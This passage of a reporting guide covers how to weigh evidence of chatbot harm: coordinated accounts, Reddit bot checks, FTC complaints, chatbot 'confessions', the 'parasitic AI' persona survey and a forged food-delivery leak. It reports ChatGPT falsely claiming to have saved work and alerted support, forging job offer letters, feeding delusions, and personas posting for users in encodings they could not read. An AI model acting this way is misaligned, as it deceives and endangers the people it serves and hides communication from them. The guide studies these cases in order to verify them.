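Here $\mu$ measures how far the group's p-values fall below what chance would give. Detecting 50 coordinated accounts among 1,000 requires a $\mu$ of about 0.5, or a typical p-value of 0.22 for each pair. Detecting five requires a $\mu$ of 2.3, or a typical p-value of 0.04. These numbers are rough because the formula is exact only for very large populations, but five invented wives could easily go unnoticed on a busy board.

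### What else looks like coordination

Ordinary people also act together. Iannucci and colleagues examined 26 known operations and seven types of action, such as sharing a link or replying to a post. They tested whether accounts acted on the same things closer together in time than chance would predict. The answer depended on the baseline for chance. One baseline scattered actions evenly over time, so two people who both post in the evening looked suspicious. Another allowed for how quickly each item had spread, so two people who shared a viral post on the same day did not. In theory, detection should have been easy in 84% of cases with the first baseline but in only 36% with the second.

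With a baseline that allowed for each account's daily habits, the theory predicted that detection was impossible in 51 cases. The software still found a statistically significant cluster in 47 of them, but the cluster matched the real operation better than chance in only 15. When the researchers combined all seven types of action and told the software how many accounts to look for, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts it picked belonged to the operation. A chart showing a tight cluster of accounts is therefore weak evidence of coordination unless it comes with a comparison group.

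Some coordinated clusters are honest. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), a study of the 2019 UK general election, found that one of the most tightly coordinated groups was made up of protesting activists. Families who organise after a chatbot harms a relative would look similar because they would share the same articles, petitions and hashtags. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. It also points out that someone running a single fake account is inauthentic but not coordinated.

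News can also make unconnected accounts look coordinated. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that its classifier raised false alarms when people were reacting to real events. After the Rolling Stone article, a burst of accounts sharing the same link and telling similar stories was to be expected.

Sam Altman ran into this difficulty on 8 September 2025 while reading r/ClaudeCode, a Reddit board for users of Anthropic's coding tool, where people were praising Codex, his own company's rival tool. As Lake (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*, he wrote that he assumed it was "all fake/bots", even though he knew Codex was growing strongly.

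A real trend can easily produce a thread like that. Suppose 50,000 people read the board and 2% of them switch to Codex in a month. If one in ten of them posts about it, the board gets 100 posts praising Codex, about three a day. The 49,000 who stayed with Claude Code have no news to share. The switchers' praise looks planted because they post it on the board they already belong to.

Altman suggested that real people had picked up chatbot phrasing, that very online people tend to change their minds together, and that platforms reward whatever gets a reaction. He also said he was more suspicious because other companies, which he didn't name, had astroturfed OpenAI, and that there were probably some bots. His private growth figures made it likely that many of the fans were real, but they couldn't show whether any particular post was, and he still suspected the thread. Most people who read threads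 about chatbot harm have no such figures.

Some evidence supports his point about phrasing. Lake describes research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that found a surge in words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in the 18 months after its release. The researchers studied YouTube videos and podcasts as well as millions of written texts, so the change wasn't limited to people pasting in a chatbot's answers.

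Shared wording in stories of chatbot harm can also come from the chatbot itself. If ten wives report that ChatGPT gave their husbands nearly the same mystical title, they may have copied one another, or the model may tend to use that title. Two honest people who ask ChatGPT to write up their notes could also end up with similar posts. Similar wording is better evidence of copying when it describes details the model couldn't have supplied, such as the same dog or hospital visit.

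### What Reddit can see

Reddit has evidence that outsiders lack, including signals from account creation and records of who votes for what. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would label permitted bots and ask some suspicious accounts to prove that a person runs them. PPC Land reports that he also said Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, which was not an increase.

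Reddit intends the human check to be rare. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the check uses methods such as Face ID and passkeys, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Passkeys are a login method that requires a physical action on a device, which suggests that a person was there, but one person could use them for many accounts. Reddit is also considering World ID, a biometric service that checks whether each user is a different individual. It plans to use government ID only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia.

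These checks don't test whether a story is true. A paid writer who invented a husband would pass them. A woman who had a chatbot draft an account of her real husband would also pass, because Huffman let individual boards decide whether to restrict AI-assisted writing instead of restricting it across the site.

In July, Reddit announced results from new systems that use language models to find coordinated fake behaviour and artificial hype. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the main target as stealth marketing meant to influence chatbots' answers. The systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and users see 20% less spam, according to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026). Reddit also cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day.

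Hutchinson took the 23 million in his headline as a sign of growing spam, but PPC Land describes it as the maximum number of views that Reddit prevents each day. Nobody can count views that never happened, so the figure must be an estimate. If it covers the same 25,000 items, Reddit is assuming that each would have drawn about 920 views.

OtterlyAI, which sells tools for tracking what chatbots say about brands, built four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and supplied the engagement itself. Chatbots cited the communities 474 times. By the company's own account, Reddit then removed all four, along with their 240 posts, for content manipulation (Tousseyn, 2026, *Reddit GEO in 2026*). But the company had already published a study describing its method, so Reddit may have learned of the communities from the study rather than detecting them itself.

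Reddit's figures don't include how many people it asked to verify themselves, how many gave up, or how many of the accounts it removed belonged to real people. Users worried about such mistakes when Huffman announced the checks. They also feared that hostile readers could report an unpopular poster as a bot, since Reddit counts users' reports as a signal. Both the software and other users might flag someone with a new account, one post and a chatbot's phrasing. If she decided that proving she was human wasn't worth it, her story could disappear, and Reddit might count it as spam in its totals. Silva and colleagues say most platforms share so little that it is extremely difficult to get data even on known operations. Outsiders would need similar data to work out how often Reddit silences a real witness.

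## Reading machine-written reports from real people

Someone who gives up trying to prove to Reddit that she is human can still complain to a regulator. Some people who complained about ChatGPT seem to have had a chatbot write the complaint, but some of them may still have experienced what they describe.

As with new accounts, machine-written prose is weaker evidence that a complaint is invented when many honest people also use chatbots to write. If one complaint in ten is invented, and 75% of inventors and 50% of honest complainants use a chatbot, a machine-written complaint has a 14% chance of being invented. If only 5% of honest complainants used a chatbot, the chance would be 63%.

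The figures above are made up, but the honest share of machine-written reports is probably large and growing. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold rise in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to ordinary people filing with AI's help. If these people account for the whole rise, at least four in five complaints now involve AI. Chen writes for a small news site, though, and the bureau's own figures would be better evidence.

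### The complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Reporters have used public records requests to obtain several batches of consumer complaints from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). WIRED obtained 200 complaints about ChatGPT, seven of which alleged delusions or similar crises. Gizmodo's *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'* draws on 93 complaints and prints eight almost verbatim. Other complaints in that batch came from people who couldn't cancel a subscription, or whose puppy fell ill after they followed ChatGPT's feeding advice. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints against several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The batches probably overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

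The FTC removed the complainants' names before releasing the files, and neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify the stories. The agency told FedScoop that it doesn't respond to every complaint but uses complaints to decide where to direct its investigators.

Two of the eight complaints that Gizmodo printed aren't in the complainant's own words. In one, from March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. The text refers to her as "the consumer" and includes the details that she had paid nothing and couldn't find a phone number for the company, which reads like a call-taker's notes on a standard set of questions. Testing it for machine writing would reveal something about the call-taker's prose or software, but nothing about the mother.

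### Three complaints read closely

The complaint that looks most like chatbot output came from someone in their thirties in Washington state. It has headings such as "Event Specifications" and "Psychological and Legal Implications", refers to the complainant as "the user", and lists "post-recursion trauma symptoms". According to the complaint, the person asked ChatGPT on 11 April 2025 to confirm that they weren't hallucinating. ChatGPT did so repeatedly, then told them that its earlier assurances might have been hallucinations. The conclusion calls the statement "admissible testimony from within the system itself" that the claim of abuse is valid.

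That phrase makes most sense if ChatGPT wrote the statement about its own behaviour at the person's request. If so, the complaint contains another example of the behaviour that prompted it. The person was distressed because ChatGPT had assured them that they were in touch with reality, and the conclusion repeats that assurance: "The user was not hallucinating."

The same complaint is also unusually easy to check. It gives a date, a subscription type, a conversation length of 57 minutes and a count of 71 exchanges. That is one exchange every 48 seconds, which is fast but possible if the messages were short. A chatbot may have miscounted the exchanges, but anyone with the chat log could check the number in minutes.

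A complaint from North Carolina changes style partway through. It opens with a request for "immediate consultation" about intellectual property theft and lists a "monetization trace" and "extraction maps". The person says they developed more than 240 concepts over about 18 active days and that OpenAI stole them all. Later they write that it took their "soulprint", and the last lines are "I'm struggling. Pleas help me. Bc I feel very alone." A chatbot may have written the legal section, but it almost certainly didn't write the ending. A reader who stopped at the extraction maps would miss the part most likely to be the person's own testimony, that they are struggling and feel alone.

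A third complaint, from Louisiana, has run-on sentences and erratic capitals, and few readers would suspect a chatbot wrote it. The person says that ChatGPT "intentionally induced" a delusion for weeks to get information from them, and that hard records prove it. The complaint sounds the most human of the three, but it gives an investigator the least to work with because it describes no conversation and quotes nothing ChatGPT wrote.

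All of these judgments about who wrote what are inferred from style. Nobody has published the drafts, or any chats in which someone might have asked a chatbot to write them. Heavy chatbot users may also have picked up the headings and vocabulary from chatbots and written the reports themselves.

One complaint in the file that FedScoop published contains firmer evidence of ChatGPT use. A free user outside the United States objected to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, which they had used during psychological rehabilitation. They cited a Google web page, and its address carries the same ChatGPT tag as the link in the attorneys general's letter, so ChatGPT probably supplied at least that reference. They also say their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication after the removal. The tag is irrelevant to that claim, which a prescription record could help check.

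### What a chatbot's "admission" can show

Many complainants offer a chatbot's confession as their best evidence. In Gizmodo's batch, a self-described independent researcher reports that ChatGPT admitted to being dangerous and programmed to deceive users. In FedScoop's file, a subscriber reports that ChatGPT admitted to ignoring their privacy settings and using their data.

A chatbot produces text that fits the conversation so far. If a user has spent an hour accusing it of lying, a confession may fit very well, especially from a sycophantic model. The model works from its training, its instructions and the conversation, and sometimes from notes on earlier chats or web search results. These normally don't include OpenAI's internal messages or its records of which data it trained on, so when the model explains why OpenAI did something, it is guessing.

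A complaint from Pennsylvania in the Gizmodo batch includes two admissions by ChatGPT, one of which is much better evidence than the other. The person, who was ill, spent 3 to 5 April 2025 writing with ChatGPT. It told them that it had saved their work, had alerted human support and was contacting the support staff every hour. It later admitted that it had contacted nobody and saved nothing. This admission is believable mainly because the person then received blank documents and fragments instead of their work. ChatGPT also told them that it had knowingly repeated their trauma because it was programmed to put the brand before customers' well-being, but it could not have learned that from the conversation.

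The same confession from several chatbots is little better as evidence than a confession from one. One European complainant wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed" that OpenAI stole their ideas. But the same company built all three, the same person questioned them, and by the complainant's account one had access to earlier chats. If the questions presupposed a theft, three models that tend to agree with users would all confirm it.

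A statement from the company's support desk is better evidence, provided that a person wrote it. One complainant quotes a "key admission" from OpenAI support that safety requirements, among other things, shape ChatGPT's answers. That is a fair description of how such products work and hardly an admission of wrongdoing. Another complainant describes being transferred to a "human support specialist" after the first replies, which suggests that those replies were automated. An investigator should therefore ask whether a person wrote a support message before treating it as the company's word.

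When the harm comes from what the chatbot wrote, the chat log is the main evidence. One person in the FedScoop file reports that from May to August 2025 ChatGPT falsely told him that hiring teams were considering him for jobs. It sent him status updates and, on 1 July, two forged offer letters with salaries of $96,500 and $122,000, which it encouraged him to show his wife. If the log contains those letters, it is proof that ChatGPT wrote them, whatever the company intended.

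This case may help explain a stranger one, in which another complainant says that Google's Bard chatbot signed a $2.5 million investment commitment and that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to pay a salary of $500,000. The claim is absurd as an account of what the three companies did, but if chatbots wrote the agreements, the person may be accurately reporting promises that they received and believed. An investigator could probably settle the question quickly by asking to see the documents.

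| What the chatbot reportedly told the user | What the chat log could establish | What it would take to show company conduct |
|---|---|---|
| It hadn't contacted support or saved any files | ChatGPT made a false promise and withdrew it | Records showing that OpenAI knew about such promises |
| It was programmed to put the brand first | ChatGPT gave this explanation | Training instructions or internal messages |
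| It had ignored a privacy setting | ChatGPT made the claim | Records of which chats OpenAI used for training |
| OpenAI had stolen the user's ideas | Several versions agreed with the user | Dated documents tracing a product to the user's chats |
| Employers wanted to hire him | ChatGPT wrote the offer letters | Evidence that OpenAI knew of similar cases and did nothing |

A reporter can easily test a chatbot's confession by opening a new chat with the memory feature off, asking the same question neutrally, and then asking the chatbot to admit to something plainly false. If it confesses to both, the original confession is very weak evidence. If it refuses, the result is harder to interpret, because the company may have changed the model since.

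A bereaved parent in the FedScoop file wrote that, during a conversation about their son's death, ChatGPT "confessed" to having made a joke about sexually assaulting a child. The word "confessed" leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT made such a joke earlier in the chat or confessed to one it never made. Either would be appalling for a grieving parent to read. The parent deleted the conversations but kept screenshots, which may show what happened.

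### Posts written by a person and a persona

Complaints are usually a single document, but on Reddit a reader can sometimes see a chatbot's writing replace a person's own. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (LessWrong, September 2025), Adele Lopez looked at people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in their chatbot. She spent most of a month searching by hand through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. She avoided using AI for the search in case it distorted the results.

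The users call themselves and their persona a "dyad". A typical first post has a short introduction by the person, then a long manifesto in which the persona declares that it is conscious. Afterwards, the account has fewer posts about its old interests, and the chatbot writes most of the comments. In the most extreme cases, the person neither writes nor signs anything. Some personas exchanged messages in an encoding that their users probably couldn't read.

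In such a post, the person's testimony is the introduction. The manifesto is better treated as evidence of what the chatbot was producing, since it reveals little about what happened to the person. Once an account posts only the persona's text, its new posts contain no testimony, though its history may still show when the person stopped writing.

Lopez arranged what she saw by month:

| 2025 | What Lopez saw |
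|---|---|
| January to March | A trickle of cases, after almost none before |
| April | A sudden rise at the start of the month, with users reporting that their AI had awakened |
| May | Introductory posts on behalf of personas, often on many boards at once |
| June | Joint projects, such as manifestos, campaigns for AI rights, new boards and prompts meant to awaken other chatbots |
| July | Frequent posts that a chatbot wrote entirely |
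| August | Less activity after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and some users returning to their old interests |

The table is a composite of different users' histories. Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that she ordered the stages partly to tell the story. The rise at the start of April is the most useful part, since it came weeks before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew at the end of that month. Lopez suspects an earlier update, from 27 March. Users attributed the rise to a change on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but that also came slightly too late to be the cause.

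She found that GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases. That is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot and, by a figure she cites, GPT-4o was handling about 65% of its queries. Even if all models started cases at the same rate, most cases would probably involve GPT-4o.

The user accounts that Lopez describes would fail many of the checks in the previous section. Some had been dormant for years, and perhaps 30% were new. They changed subject abruptly, posted the same thing on many boards and shared an odd vocabulary of spirals, recursion and flames. An investigator could easily take them for a bot network. Lopez thought they belonged to real people using similar chatbots, but she describes no check on who ran them, and impostors could have run a few.

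She had recorded 115 cases and guessed, without much confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in all. In the comments under the post, one reader pointed out that most people write little or nothing online. If affected users are equally quiet, more than a million people could be involved, but if the personas push their users to post, a few thousand is about right. With 5,000 people posting, for example, the total would be 10,000 if half of those affected post and a million if one in 200 does.

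Another commenter asked Lopez what supported her claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic. She replied that it was her own assessment, conceded she may have overstated it, and edited the post. Her 115 cases include people who weren't delusional, so they can't be used as a count of AI psychosis cases.

The most substantial objection was that she had studied the text and not the people. She never specified what the users' delusions were. If they sincerely believed that a conscious being needed their help, posting on its behalf might be misguided altruism, and calling the chatbot a parasite would explain little. Lopez answered that she hadn't wanted to draw hostile attention to strangers or to psychoanalyse them. When another reader asked for interviews, she agreed they would be very helpful. She also had few chat transcripts, only one of which seemed to tell a complete story. The survey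 is good evidence that a distinctive kind of post became common in spring 2025, but much weaker evidence of what the users went through.

Lopez noticed that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and concluded that someone had leaked or stolen them. This may explain some complaints to the FTC. If a model gives thousands of people similar ideas about recursion and consciousness, many will come across their own idea elsewhere. The person in North Carolina with 240 supposedly stolen concepts, or the European with three confessions, may have had that experience and mistaken it for theft.

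### The #Keep4o posts

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks.

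Lai did not screen for inauthentic accounts, deliberately kept posts from organisations and automated accounts, and treated every post as one unit of public discussion. That is reasonable for a study of what people could see under the hashtag. But the 27% is a share of posts, so we can't infer from it how many people felt bereaved.

Counting each account once would have been a simple safeguard, and it could have made a large difference because the posts came from only 381 accounts. More than half of these posted once, while one posted 79 times. The ten busiest accounts wrote 416 posts, or 28% of the total, slightly more than the 402 posts that expressed attachment. It is very unlikely that these ten accounts wrote nearly all of the attachment posts, but the published counts don't rule it out.

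The paper's most striking number is even more fragile. Among posts that used strongly coercive language, such as "forced", 52% also claimed that users' rights were at stake, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned little or no loss of choice. But only 31 posts used such strong language, and 16 of them made the claim, so a few very active accounts could have produced the pattern, which Lai calls suggestive.

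Some of the posts Lai quotes sound like GPT-4o, including one that begins "4o isn't just output" and calls it "continuity, trust, and healing". A user who loved the model might well have asked it to write its own defence. The phrasing would then be the model's, but the user's attachment could still be real. The post also mentions "thousands of us", a number that deserves no weight whether the user or the model wrote it.

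### Getting the testimony out of the text

A reader can use a machine-written report by first listing the checkable facts, then setting aside the phrasing and the theory of causes without holding them against the person. The table does this for a complaint in the Gizmodo batch from someone in Virginia in their early sixties.

| Part of the complaint | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| Over several weeks, ChatGPT told the person about murder investigations and threats to assassinate them | Fact; look for it in the chat log |
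| The person asked directly whether this was real, and ChatGPT sometimes told them that it was | Fact; search the log for the question |
| The person went more than 24 hours without sleep | Fact; ask relatives, and compare the times of messages |
| The person prepared to start a business on a system that doesn't exist | Fact; look for emails, receipts or registrations |
| "Trauma by simulation" and "unregulated narrative" | Phrasing; ignore it |
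| ChatGPT directly caused the sleeplessness and fear | Theory; record it as the person's belief |

The second row matters most. If someone asked whether the threats were real and ChatGPT confirmed them, the log would show a serious failure even if the person was already ill.

The next step is to ask for the person's own words, ideally by phone and with an open question such as "What happened first?" Some people can't easily write an account unaided. The complainant in Pennsylvania found typing and reading difficult because of their illness, and others may be writing in a second language. It also helps to ask for the notes or prompt they gave the chatbot. A rough message such as "my husband stopped sleeping in May, write this up for the FTC" is closer to testimony than the polished page it produced, and comparing the two shows which details the chatbot added. A detail that appears only in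 the chatbot's version may be an invention the person never noticed, so it is better to ask about it before concluding that they lied.

An exchange under Lopez's post shows how questions can bring out more detail. One commenter described a personal episode that ran from April to late June and attributed it to an undocumented "Human-AI Dyad State", a kind of hypnotic trance. They reported boundless energy, hardly any need for food or sleep, and a broken arm that didn't hurt. Another reader replied that this was a textbook description of mania. The first commenter then remembered buying many books on philosophy, mathematics and the occult, and agreed that mania fitted fairly well, though not completely. They had revised their explanation within a few messages without changing the facts they reported.

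The person added the detail about the books after someone had pointed to a list of symptoms, so it is less reliable than what the person volunteered. An interviewer should therefore wait until the person has finished before suggesting any explanation.

Finally, when several reports share wording, readers should treat that wording as the work of one author, who may be the chatbot. In Gizmodo's batch, people in Florida, Washington and Virginia all describe what ChatGPT did as simulation and object that nobody warned them or marked the content as unreal. They may have reached this explanation separately. But if ChatGPT helped write the complaints, it could have supplied the explanation, and three complaints that repeat it would be no better evidence for it than one.

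The events still count separately. The Florida complainant describes a spiritual mentor that turned out to be synthetic, the Washington one describes an hour of reassurance followed by a reversal, and the Virginia one describes threats of assassination. A reporter with a spreadsheet of cases could put what happened in one column and the person's explanation in another, and count agreement between cases only in the first.

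## Verifying a single witness

Before a case goes into that spreadsheet, a reporter has to check that the witness exists and that their records are genuine. In summer 2025, a Canadian recruiter gave The New York Times his entire ChatGPT history, and other evidence supported his story. In January 2026, a supposed whistleblower sent several newsrooms forged evidence against a food-delivery company and briefly fooled an experienced reporter.

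### The food-delivery whistleblower

On 2 January 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a 586-word confession. The poster claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large food-delivery company, which he didn't name. He said the company gave drivers a "desperation score" based on how readily they took bad orders, then hid better-paid orders from the most desperate. He also said it slowed ordinary deliveries to make paid priority ones look fast. The case is a useful example of how to check a witness because a reporter who was nearly fooled described the whole exchange with the poster, though the story wasn't about a chatbot.

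That reporter was Casey Newton, who covers technology companies. According to his Platformer article *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the post got about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. Newton messaged the poster through Reddit and shared his contact details on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The man replied nine minutes later.

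He first sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name and picture covered. The next morning he sent an 18-page paper, marked "Confidential" on every page, that seemed to come from a research group at Uber and described the system behind the desperation score. Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first. Its charts and formulas resembled those in the AI papers he was used to reading, he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense, and it was exactly what he had hoped to find.

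The man then said he had given the paper to other reporters and asked when Newton would publish. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain it, the man answered "Not really". Newton uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect the SynthID watermark in pictures from Google's AI tools. Gemini found that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, and the man replied "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also read the paper and found various mistakes. He explained that companies describe their experiments in narrow documents and don't write down sinister plans.

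Many of these clues would also fit a frightened employee who was telling the truth:

| Clue | How an honest source could produce it |
|---|---|
| New account | He opened a throwaway account to protect his job |
| Fluent post, misspelt messages | He had a chatbot rewrite the post, perhaps to disguise his style |
| Google watermark on the badge | He used a Google AI tool to cover his name |
| No colleague to vouch for him | He feared that a colleague would report him |
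| Refusal to give a name | He didn't trust a reporter he had met the day before |

The badge's design is much harder to explain innocently. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* reports that Uber later confirmed to The Verge that Uber Eats-branded employee badges don't exist. Uber had an interest in discrediting the post, but any employee with a real badge could have contradicted the company. The paper was also suspicious because it backed up every claim in the post, including one about evading regulators, which doesn't belong in a technical description of how an app assigns orders.

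When The Verge checked the post with AI detectors and chatbots, Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated it probably machine-written, ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it human, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. Pangram and GPTZero have done well in independent tests, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the overall count. Even a correct result wouldn't have exposed the hoax because, as a Slashdot commenter pointed out, a genuine witness careful enough to post from a library might well use a chatbot to disguise his style.

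Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Alex Schultz of Hard Reset, who also received a fake internal document from the poster and concluded that the man wanted someone to publish a libellous scoop. The poster never answered Restaurant Business, a trade magazine. For *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve*, the magazine consulted the industry expert Harry Campbell, who said that customers who pay for priority get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders. That doesn't rule out a company slowing everyone else's orders, so it is a weaker refutation than the magazine presents. Still, asking an outside expert is a useful check because it requires nothing from the poster.

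Some outlets had already treated the claims as credible, according to *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026). The Verge had published an early link to the thread and asked readers which company it was about. Pixel Envy found that item still uncorrected after The Verge's own reporter had exposed the post.

The story spread partly because delivery companies had mistreated drivers before. An invented story about ChatGPT and a husband with a sacred mission would spread more easily for the same reason, because many readers already know of true ones.

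### Why effort no longer vouches for a document

Newton wrote that for most of his career he would have found the paper highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. Few pranksters would spend days writing 18 pages of technical detail to fool one reporter. Someone can now generate such a paper in minutes and a badge in seconds.

A long internal document can now count against a source, at least until someone who knows the subject has read it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 100 in every 1,000 genuine whistleblowers can supply such a document, and that 1 in every 1,000 hoaxers used to forge one. If a reporter heard from equal numbers of each, 99% of the documents would be genuine. If half of all hoaxers can now forge one, that figure drops to 17%.

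Easily made forgeries also use up reporters' time. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton that people can now fabricate evidence good enough to need checking, and can do so on a scale that wasn't possible before. He assumed that the delivery hoax was a prank, but noted that Russian operations also use false leads to keep newsrooms busy.

Chat logs are particularly easy to fake. A forger can have a language model write the chatbot's half, and a detector can't expose the forgery by flagging that half as machine-written, because the chatbot's half of a genuine log is machine-written too. A forger can't easily produce confirmation from people and institutions outside his control.

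### Allan Brooks's transcript

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, spent three weeks in May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. The New York Times made the first contact after he posted a comment about his experience on Reddit, though Michigan Public gives a different impression. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) tells the story, and the Indian news site DT Next reprinted the article, including its note on methods.

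The reporters asked for Brooks's whole ChatGPT history and received a full export, a copy of past conversations that users can download. They analysed the part that began on 6 May, when Brooks asked about the number pi. That part ran to more than 3,000 pages, with about 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT. The reporters read hundreds of pages themselves, used AI to search excerpts and summarise each day, and wrote code to check the statistics.

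The totals are consistent. Brooks wrote 90,000 words over some 5,000 exchanges, or about 18 words a message. The conversation took 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day, which is more believable of Brooks than of most people because he was skipping meals and staying up late, and his work was suffering.

Evidence from outside the chat supported Brooks's account. He had texted screenshots and business ideas to Louis, his best friend of 20 years, and later told him to forget everything. He had also emailed government agencies and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, so other people should hold records of his claims. After he reported what had happened, an OpenAI support agent wrote to him about "a critical failure in the safeguards".

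The note on methods doesn't describe any test for tampering, and an export consists of ordinary files that its owner could edit. However, the reporters sent parts of the transcript to OpenAI, and the article doesn't mention the company calling them fake. OpenAI had a strong reason to object to a forgery because the Times was suing it over copyright, as the article disclosed.

Futurism reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the exchange. *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article in Chinese translation, reports that he found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Because Adler worked from the same transcript as the reporters, his findings are useful for checking their interpretation but do little to show whether the transcript is genuine.

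The transcript wasn't enough to diagnose Brooks. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of it, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan was judging from text, and the therapist first saw him in July, after the episode had ended. A reporter could safely write that ChatGPT encouraged a false belief for three weeks, but not that it gave him psychosis.

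### Six steps from a reply to a court record

The steps below run roughly from weakest to strongest. Few witnesses can complete all of them, and how many steps a reporter needs depends on what the article will say.

A reply to a message shows only that someone controls the account. The delivery hoaxer, for example, replied to Newton within minutes. A forger can have a chatbot answer written questions for weeks. A phone call makes that harder, as does asking about the same event again a few days later, since invented details tend to shift. But people who have been very ill also muddle dates, so a contradiction about something they would surely remember, such as whether they have children, is stronger evidence of fabrication. Silence proves little, because someone who opened an account for one post may never log in again.

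**Identity.** The next step is to learn the person's real name, which the reporter can keep out of print. The Times withheld Louis's surname, for example. Anyone can generate a fake badge or driving licence. A live video call is better evidence, but a determined forger can now fake that too. The reporter should look for records of the person that predate the story, such as a work listing or a local news item, and use them to make contact. If a woman says she teaches at a school, the reporter can ring the school's published number and ask for her without saying why. If the testimony is about a relative, the reporter also has to confirm that the relative exists and that the two are related. These checks don't show that the story is true, since a real person can make up a story.

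A complete chat log lets the reporter check what the chatbot wrote, and in what order. The simplest forgery is a set of screenshots, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before capturing it. A forger can also have a model write hundreds of pages and paste them into a document. A long forgery may mention a feature or model that didn't exist on the stated date, or pack too many messages into an hour. It may also lack unrelated everyday questions, whereas Brooks's history included recipes for his sons and a question about whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. The best test is to have the witness open the conversation in the chatbot's own app while sharing their screen, and search for phrases that the reporter chooses.

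**An account export or share link.** A share link lets the reporter read a copy of the conversation on the company's website instead of one the witness supplies. A forger might build a lookalike site, but the web address would reveal the forgery. An export covers much more but is easier to edit. It is better to have both. OpenAI's *Data Export* says the export lists the user's shared links with the ID of each conversation, so the reporter can compare the two versions line by line. A reporter with doubts can ask the witness to request a fresh export during a call and forward it at once.

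| Form of the log | What it can leave out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Everything outside the frame | Watch the witness open the same chat and scroll through it |
| ChatGPT share link | Later messages and custom instructions | Compare it with the export; ask what came next |
| Claude share link | Later messages and attached files | Ask for the files |
| Account export | Conversations that the user deleted earlier | Compare it with texts, emails and screenshots from the time |
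| The company's own records | Whatever the company no longer keeps | Compare them with the user's copy |

**Relatives or clinicians.** Someone else who saw the events can confirm what a chat log can't, such as sleeplessness, spending or a hospital visit. A forger may recruit a friend to pose as a spouse, or supply a "doctor" who has only an email address. To check a clinician, the reporter can find the clinic's number independently. The reporter will also need the patient's written consent, because a real clinician will normally refuse to talk without it. An honest relative may know only what the witness told them, so it helps to ask relatives what they saw before telling them what the witness said. Louis was a good witness to Brooks's behaviour, but he had been drawn into the delusion too, so his belief in the formula was not evidence that it worked.

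**Medical or court records.** Hospitals and courts make these records for their own purposes, often before any reporter asks. Someone can edit a discharge letter in minutes, so the reporter should ask the hospital to send it directly, with the patient's authorisation. The court can supply a filing if the reporter has the case number.

Even with a genuine record, the reader has to check whose account it gives. When a doctor writes that "patient reports ChatGPT told him to stop his medication", the note confirms that the patient said this and when, but not what the chatbot wrote. A legal complaint gives one side's allegations, though it may also include direct evidence. Gizmodo's *‘It Talked About Kidnapping Me’* describes the suit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, which includes an hour-long recording of chatbots on Character.AI, a companion service, drawing a self-described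 13-year-old user into sexual situations. The recording is direct evidence of how the bots answered someone who gave that age, but not of what they wrote to Setzer. Logs that a company hands over under a court order are probably the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote to a particular person, because the other side can challenge them.

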